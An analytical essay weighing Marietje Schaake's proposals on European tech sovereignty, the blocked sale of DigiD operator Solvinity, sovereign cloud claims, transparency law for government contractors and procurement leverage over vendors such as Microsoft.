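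OpenAI says the programme protects human rights, stops governments from using AI to "amass control" and gives countries legal jurisdiction over their data, and it presents American AI as the alternative to China's. That may be a reason for Washington to approve the deal, but it does not answer Schaake's question about free expression. Schaake did overstate her case in two places, however. She wrote that OpenAI would own every layer of the technology, but an Emirati company, G42, was to build the data centre in Abu Dhabi. She also said that the infrastructure would contain "a critical backdoor". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, but she had described a legal power to demand data.

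Events soon partly answered Schaake's question about what would happen if Washington could switch off other countries' AI. In *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, Meyers (2026) wrote in July that the US government had just forbidden Anthropic to give foreigners access to its most advanced models, citing fears that the models could be used in cyberattacks. Whatever the motive, European customers would have lost access. A government can avoid this risk by downloading a model and running it on its own machines, although it may have to settle for a less capable one.

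### The attempted sale of Solvinity

DigiD is the login that Dutch residents use to file tax returns and deal with health insurers, pension funds and local councils. The government agency Logius provides it, but the Amsterdam company Solvinity operates the platform it runs on. Solvinity also runs the government's message box for citizens and supplies the justice ministry, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity*.

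In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity for €100 million. Dutch MPs feared that the US government might obtain DigiD data or block access to DigiD, as Techzine's *Regulator investigates Kyndryl's acquisition of Dutch Solvinity* reported. The government first tried to reduce the risk through negotiation. In February 2026 it told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that it was seeking extra guarantees from both companies on data security, control and continuity. Kyndryl also came to parliament to reassure MPs, but could promise only to do its best, according to Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026).

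The competition authority, ACM, cleared the deal that month because the concerns had nothing to do with competition. On 25 May, on the advice of the investment screening bureau, the junior minister for the digital economy, Willemijn Aerdts, banned the sale under a telecommunications law that lets the state screen takeovers. In her letter, published as Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), she said she had acted then because she had serious indications that the companies were about to complete the deal. She also said that the screening treats all countries alike. Kyndryl said it was extremely disappointed.

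Solvinity and its majority shareholder asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the ban. In July the judge refused, finding no urgency. The judge held that Aerdts had the power to ban the deal and could reasonably see it as a threat to the public interest, but that she still had to consider whether lighter measures would be enough. The court also criticised her for trying to keep too much of the file secret and ordered her to pay the other parties' costs, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*.

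Kyndryl gave up its takeover of Solvinity in August. The Hague Insider's *Dutch government upholds ban on Kyndryl takeover of DigiD supplier Solvinity* (2026) reported that Aerdts reviewed the ban in October and upheld it. On 3 December news came that Solvinity's side had appealed to the courts. The DigiD contract runs until August 2028, and the government plans to award the next one under defence and security rules, which let it exclude bidders from countries whose laws could force access to Dutch data.

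In January, before the ban, Schaake used the case to argue that a takeover can "instantly" change whether critical infrastructure is sovereign. The state did have time to stop this takeover, and a law that allowed it to, but it came close to losing control of who ran the platform. It may also have passed up a simpler solution, which was to buy Solvinity itself and so deal with the outsourcing as well as the foreign ownership. Solvinity's lawyers told the court that the company had offered itself to the state before looking for another buyer, and that the state did not take up the offer, according to Nieuws.nl's *Overheid wilde Solvinity niet kopen, zegt bedrijf* (2026).

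### Is technology either sovereign or foreign?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe, promising to keep data local and under local control. Schaake quotes the cybersecurity expert Fleur van Leusden, who compares such offers to vegan chicken breast. Schaake concludes that technology "is either sovereign or it is foreign."

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026. It has its own data centres, German operating companies and staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says it could keep running if it lost contact with the rest of the world. Amazon still owns it, though, and a legal study cited by the Dutch government found that American access to data there was unlikely but conceivable.

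The word "conceivable" supports Schaake's legal point, because no arrangement of subsidiaries removes the American parent, but "unlikely" is a reason not to treat the service as equivalent to an ordinary American cloud. A ministry might reasonably accept a small risk for its published statistics and refuse it for DigiD, but a choice between sovereign and foreign doesn't distinguish between these cases.

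American companies call the CLOUD Act danger purely theoretical and say they have never received requests under it, according to ITdaily's *Kyndryl barred from acquiring DigiD host*. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because American orders can require the recipient to keep them secret. In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened.

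European ownership does not always keep data out of reach of foreign courts either. In 2025 a Canadian court upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. Solvinity belongs to a British private equity firm, Vitruvian Partners, so by Schaake's rule DigiD was already running on foreign technology when Kyndryl made its bid. Yet in her column she presented the sale as the moment when DigiD would start to do so.

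The European Commission measures sovereignty by degree. In an October 2025 cloud tender worth up to €180 million, it scored bidders on eight objectives, including exposure to foreign law and reliance on foreign suppliers, using five levels from no sovereignty to full sovereignty. This scoring is more useful than Schaake's slogan to an official comparing bids.

### Would a European alternative work?

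Schaake's remedy is the Eurostack, a proposal for European alternatives at every layer of digital technology, from chips and cloud to applications. In *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle*, she and Max von Thun called it a key step in defending Europe's ability to act independently and said that sovereignty is about more than competitiveness. A Eurostack service could therefore be worth buying even if it were somewhat worse or more expensive than an American one.

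The main objection to building European alternatives is how much more they would cost. The economist Francesca Bria and colleagues set out a plan in 2025 that put the investment at about €300 billion over ten years. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by American tech companies, put the cost at more than €5 trillion. The higher figure makes sense only if Europe tries to replicate most of what American companies already sell, which Schaake does not ask for.

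Schaake responds to concerns about cost by saying that governments already spend heavily on technology and could spend the same money differently. She told the senators that tenders were an important and neglected way to send the market a signal. Redirecting that spending would give European vendors customers, which they need at least as much as subsidies. Switching would still cost money, because an agency that migrates has to retrain its staff and may have to run two systems at once. Schaake also told the senators that European companies would need easier access to capital, so she does not expect tenders to be enough on their own.

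One senator asked whether the danger might pass with the next American president, since ending the dependence could take ten or twenty years. "Hope is not a strategy," Schaake answered. In her paper, she similarly responds to those who say it is already too late by arguing that nobody can call the attempt a failure before seriously making it. That is a fair answer, but it does not show which layers are worth attempting first.

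Office software looks like a sensible place to start. Marleen Stikker, director of the Amsterdam research institute Waag Futurelab, told the same hearing that the German government had already taken large steps towards adopting Nextcloud, an open-source alternative for storing and sharing files. She expected the Dutch parliament's IT department to call a similar move impossible because its staff had trained on Microsoft's products.

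Independence is much harder to achieve lower in the technology stack, where European firms rely on American ones. Mistral, the French AI company, trains its models on American Nvidia chips. Passchier wrongly told the senators that Microsoft had in effect taken over Mistral, when it had bought only a small stake. Stikker warned that start-ups funded by venture capital tend to end up with the big American companies. She also said, correctly, that even ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, has to follow American limits on what it may sell. A European cloud could therefore lose its supply of new chips in a serious dispute with the United States, though it would keep running on those it had already installed.

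A public stack is meant to be digital infrastructure that serves public purposes and that no large tech firm owns. In Stikker's version, communities hold the core through foundations or associations, and businesses build services around it. Passchier warned against creating a European Big Tech, because in thirty years Europe might have the same problem the United States has now. Using a large European vendor would free the Dutch state from American orders, but the state would still be outsourcing. A public stack could help with both problems, provided the state employed people who could run it.

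EU law may soon define for public buyers what counts as a sovereign provider. Schaake wrote in January that the coming Cloud and AI Development Act was meant to set standards showing which providers truly answer to European law and democratic institutions. Public bodies could then compare bids against a common definition instead of relying on each vendor's own. Meyers objects that the Commission's wider Tech Sovereignty Package concentrates on reducing risk and does too little to build on Europe's technological strengths. Even a good standard would have to apply after the contract is signed, because a vendor that qualifies when the contract is awarded can, like Solvinity, be up for sale before it ends.

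## What would she change in contracts and transparency law, and would it work?

Schaake wants to change both the law that covers companies doing government work and the contracts those companies sign. Her legal proposal is the public accountability extension. Under the book's definition, quoted by GCN Press, any law that keeps government bodies transparent and accountable would apply equally to technology companies when they "execute tasks on behalf of the government". Schaake told Futurepolis that this would bring oversight of digital services up to the level of other services and force governments to answer for what they outsource.

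### What the extension covers

The examples Schaake gave Stanford HAI were police hacking by contractors, discriminatory software and failed freedom of information requests. Only the information requests clearly fit the book's definition, which is about transparency and accountability. Bans on police hacking and discrimination limit what the state may do. In the interview she said more loosely that a company acting in a government's name should be as accountable as the government, which covers all three examples. Anyone drafting the law would have to choose between the two versions.

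American law already covers some hacking and discrimination by contractors and the agencies that hire them. Courts can treat a company that searches a phone for the police as an agent of the police, so constitutional limits on searches still apply. The Constitution also binds an agency that discriminates with purchased software, but claimants usually have to prove that the agency meant to discriminate, which is very hard when the bias comes from a model's training data. Claimants would face the same difficulty if the rule also applied to the vendor. Mandatory testing before purchase would probably help more. Hickok and Hu (2024), in *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, pointed out that American procurement rules did not require bidders to assess their data or their products' potential bias.

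### A journalist asks about a fraud model

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to pick out claimants for fraud investigation. A vendor built the model and runs it on its own servers. A journalist asks the agency what raises a claimant's score, how often the model is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about some groups.

When a journalist requests records under a typical information law, the agency searches its own files and finds the contract, some invoices and a slide presentation. The vendor has the test results. The agency may have to fetch them if the vendor holds them on its behalf, but the vendor can say it ran the tests for its own purposes and owns the results. If the agency has a technical document, it asks the vendor whether it can release the document, and the vendor calls it a trade secret. Nobody at the agency can judge whether that is true, so the journalist receives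 a contract with several pages blacked out.

Under the extension, the vendor would have to keep proper records, search them and answer requests as the agency would. The journalist would have a good chance of getting the error rates, if anyone had measured them. But a law that applies equally to companies also gives them its exemptions, and most information laws exempt trade secrets. Much would therefore stay secret. For example, the vendor could still refuse to say what raises a claimant's score.

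That exemption is broad in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that companies no longer had to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. In her 2020 column *Tech groups cannot be allowed to hide from scrutiny*, Schaake accepted that companies need protection from competitors but said the scope of that protection had to be "clarified and balanced" where democracy and the rule of law were at stake. A law could do this by letting a regulator order disclosure when the public interest outweighs the vendor's. An agency could also list in its tender the documents it will publish, so that companies that object can choose not to bid.

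Journalists have already obtained a model like the one in the example. Accenture built the first version of a system that Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for investigation, and the city later took over its development. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED got the model through information requests and showed in 2023 that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. The city could release the model because it had a copy, and a contract can ensure that a government gets one without a new law.

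### Subcontractors, email and enforcement

The vendor in the example might buy address histories from a data broker and rent its servers from Amazon. If the duty to disclose stopped at the vendor, the vendor could move anything it wanted to hide to a subcontractor. But if the duty covered every supplier, Amazon would have to answer questions about a benefits system it knows nothing about. A reasonable rule would cover the broker, whose data affects people's scores, and exempt a company that only rents out servers.

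General-purpose services raise a similar problem. A ministry that uses Microsoft for email can search its own mailboxes, so there is little reason to send information requests to Microsoft. The answer is less clear when officials use an ordinary AI chatbot to summarise fraud files. The chatbot may influence decisions, but its maker may not know what the officials are using it for, so the agency should keep the record. Kolbe-Guyot reports that the extension also covers official communications on private messaging platforms. There too it makes more sense to put the duty on the official, because a company that encrypts messages end to end cannot read them.

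Schaake's definition does not name an enforcer. Journalists could send requests directly to companies, but then an information commissioner would have to supervise thousands of firms. It would be simpler for journalists to keep sending requests to the agency and for the law to require the vendor to supply the records.

Florida does roughly this. Its public records law counts a business acting on behalf of a public agency as an agency, and contracts must require such a business to keep records and provide copies when the agency asks. A contractor that fails to do so can face penalties and may have to pay the requester's legal costs. The extension is therefore workable, but it has limits. Florida also exempts trade secrets, and its courts must weigh several factors to decide which contractors act on an agency's behalf.

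Britain's experience is less encouraging. Its Freedom of Information Act lets ministers designate a contractor as a public authority for the services it provides. By 2019, nearly two decades after the act passed, no minister had done so.

American federal transparency law covers records that a contractor manages for an agency, but little else that contractors hold. Aman and Rookard (2019), in *Private Government and the Transparency Deficit*, argue that the law is outdated now that private firms have a part in almost every area of government. Contractors made up more than 40 per cent of the federal workforce in 2015, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Baranetsky (2024), in *Growing Corporate Secrecy*, proposes giving citizens a right of access to some of the data held by companies, including government contractors. That would help a claimant see her own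 file more than it would help a journalist get a system's error rates.

### What she would write into contracts

Schaake called for tougher procurement before the book. In a speech reported in ITPro's *Black Hat Europe* (2021), she said that technology procurement for critical infrastructure should be as strict as in banking, and that governments should disclose what they buy. She has since told FARSIGHT that public bodies should use their position as major customers to demand transparency about AI decisions and to insist on systems that do not discriminate or leak data.

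A public body can make such demands when it scores bids or in the contract itself. The invented benefits agency could give extra points to bidders that let outside researchers test their models, but a cheaper bidder that doesn't allow this might still win. Or it could require this access in the contract, along with a right to new test results after every update and lower payments if the error rate passes a limit. The contract terms are stronger, provided someone at the agency reads the results.

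Schaake also wants model contracts for schools, hospitals, libraries and local councils, which often don't know how to write a technology contract and are too small to negotiate one. A template gives them the wording, but a single school cannot make Google sign it. Dutch schools and universities overcame this by negotiating together, and in 2021 Google agreed to change its privacy terms for them.

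She would pair these contracts with more expertise inside the state. Her proposals include an expert service for government and the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995. She told Hendrix that parliaments should have a technology hub modelled on their legal services. Technology affects health, education and transport, so a single specialist committee cannot deal with it, and without independent advice lawmakers depend on lobbyists. Since the 1980s, the European Parliament has had a panel that studies new technologies. A hub would add to the panel's work if members could consult it while drafting laws.

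Schaake's last two proposals are disclosure rules. The first would require disclosure when AI is in use, so claimants in the benefits example would learn that a model had picked them out. The second would require companies to reveal who is behind a bid to build a data centre. GCN Press, retelling an example from the book, says Google used a pseudonym in 2019 to obtain tax cuts for a data centre in Texas, and residents learned the company's name too late to object. Schaake told Stanford HAI about part-time Dutch councillors who had to decide on such projects while facing billion-dollar companies and their lawyers. She also wants energy use disclosed.

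Requiring companies to disclose who owns a proposed data centre is probably her easiest proposal to enforce, because a council can refuse to consider an application until it knows the owner. This isn't a rule about outsourcing, since a council that approves a data centre isn't buying anything. Companies have one legitimate reason for secrecy: land prices rise when sellers hear that Google is interested. That might justify hiding a company's name while it buys land, but not while it asks for a tax break.

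### How much buying power do governments have?

Futurepolis' interviewer doubted that governments had much leverage. He said the federal spending website showed Microsoft receiving about $500 million from government contracts in fiscal 2023, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue. Schaake replied, "Well, they can still change the contracts," and added that governments can have leverage if they assert themselves.

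She could have challenged the figure because the spending website lists payments under the company that signed the contract. When an agency buys Microsoft licences from Dell, the money appears under Dell. In 2026 the Pentagon awarded Dell a five-year, $9.69 billion agreement covering the department's Microsoft licences, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Targets 'License Sprawl' With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*. The contract database HigherGov lists another five-year Microsoft agreement, worth up to $4.65 billion, that the Department of Veterans Affairs awarded to Dell in 2025.

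Together these agreements come to about $2.9 billion a year, nearly six times the interviewer's figure of $500 million. They date from after 2023, their values are ceilings or estimates, and Dell keeps a share, so they do not give a corrected total, but they make it very likely that $500 million was far too low. The interviewer's point still holds, because $2.9 billion is only about 1 per cent of the $281.7 billion in revenue reported in Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

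The book's own claim, as reported by GCN Press, that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google have received hundreds of billions of dollars in government contracts in recent years is harder to check. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Software Licenses* (2024) put federal spending on IT and cybersecurity at more than $100 billion a year, but its auditors could not say which software products cost the most, because agencies' records were incomplete and some contracts did not price products separately. None of the nine agencies they examined closely had fully worked out whether it was buying too many or too few of its main licences. Bargaining well is hard without that information, which supports Schaake's case for expertise.

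A government's share of a vendor's revenue is also a crude measure of its leverage. A vendor may care about a government customer because other customers copy it, or because a rival wants the contract. Microsoft's 2019 change to its privacy terms supports Schaake better than any revenue figure does. Microsoft changed the terms for business customers worldwide after negotiating them with the Dutch justice ministry, which spent far less than the US government.

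Pooled buying has also lowered prices. The Pentagon expects its new agreement to save $422 million a year, and in September 2025 the federal government's central purchasing agency, GSA (2025), announced steep discounts from Microsoft. But a discount on more Microsoft products can deepen the dependence that made bargaining difficult. The Veterans Affairs agreement attracted two bids, but both were to sell Microsoft licences.

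### Would anyone enforce a third strike?

Schaake told Project Syndicate that software and cybersecurity companies should lose access to government contracts after a few instances of negligence or discrimination. She told Albergotti (2024), in *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, that failing to do what they promised should also count as a strike. She told Futurepolis that Microsoft would be "very eligible for being struck out".

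American officials can already bar a company from federal contracts for seriously failing to perform, and EU law lets public bodies reject bidders with a record of significant failures on earlier contracts. Schaake's rule would take away some of that discretion. It would need a careful definition of a strike, since a company with thousands of contracts will have more failures than a small company. If every reported breach counted, vendors would also have a reason to hide breaches.

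Lock-in is a bigger obstacle. After Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal federal data, the company offered agencies its more expensive security tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them. ProPublica reported that former Microsoft salespeople expected agencies to find it too costly to switch afterwards, and many agencies later started paying. Microsoft said it was answering an urgent government request and that agencies were free to choose other vendors. Either way, the government became more dependent on Microsoft as a result of a security failure that might have earned the company a strike.

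A later case tests the threat more directly. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that federal reviewers spent years trying to establish how well Microsoft protected data in GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government information, then authorised it anyway. One reviewer called the company's documentation "a pile of shit", according to an excerpt in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026). The authorisation carried a warning to buyers but still helped Microsoft win more government business. Kiteworks argues in *The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken* that GCC High was already too embedded to reject. Kiteworks sells competing security products, but its explanation fits the events.

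A government that could not refuse one product is unlikely to ban its maker. Microsoft would know this, so a general three-strikes rule would do little to deter the vendor Schaake most wants to discipline, though it would seriously threaten small companies that are easy to replace. A narrower penalty would be more believable, such as barring a vendor from new contracts for the product that failed while agencies prepare to switch to another. Agencies would need to plan and pay for the switch before the third strike.

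### What governments adopted in 2025 and 2026

Several of Schaake's ideas now exist in some form. In 2025 a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated voluntary model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Social Europe's *Europe's €2 Trillion Lever* (2026), an article sponsored by a federation of public service unions, argues that EU procurement law already allows conditions on rights and transparency, and that only the political decision to impose them is missing.

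American federal rules go further on paper. A White House budget office memo from April 2025 told agencies to protect against lock-in when they buy AI, for instance by making sure they can move their data and models. A second memo, in December, required language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. An analysis in Lawfare found that the later memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and exempts existing contracts. The memo also shows that whoever is in power will decide which "public values" a contract protects, and these may not be the ones Schaake has in mind.

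Registers of government algorithms are the closest thing to her rule on disclosing AI use. France requires public agencies to list their algorithmic tools and publish the rules behind them, according to E Pluribus Unum's *How open government can prevent digital redlining*. Britain made a similar register compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but by late November none had registered an AI system under the new requirement. Dozens of entries followed after the press reported this.

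There is little evidence yet that any of this has changed how systems treat people. American public bodies rarely ask questions specific to AI when they buy it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They may not ask whether the vendor has tested for bias, whether they can see the training data or how the model reaches its decisions. Better clauses would also miss a good deal of AI, because nobody attaches conditions when there is no tender, as with free pilots and new features in software that agencies already have. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025) warned that agencies often get AI in these ways.

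### Who would vote for it?

The Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer called the extension Schaake's most promising idea but complained that she offers little advice on winning political support for such measures, especially in a country where many voters distrust regulation. Schaake told Stanford HAI that citizens should keep raising the issue, particularly in American states, many of which are passing technology laws that Congress can't or won't pass. Her advice suggests where to start but doesn't explain how to win enough support to pass such measures.

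The extension also faces a political problem because it would expose governments as well as companies. The politicians who would have to pass it are among those who benefit from the present secrecy. The original US Freedom of Information Act faced the same resistance. Its supporters first proposed it in 1955, according to Shorenstein Center's *We need a Freedom of Information Act for Big Tech* (2025), and it became law only in 1966.

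Contracts are an easier route because a minister can often change them without a vote, but this also makes it easier to use them to weaken safeguards. The Pentagon used its buying power to punish Anthropic for keeping safeguards when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing certain military uses. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) reported that another part of the government was meanwhile rewriting procurement rules to prevent another such dispute. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, object that dependence on private AI moves policymaking from Congress into contracts on which the public has no say. That would also conflict with Schaake's own standard of democratic control, even if she liked the terms. Agencies could partly address this objection by publishing draft terms for comment before they invite bids.
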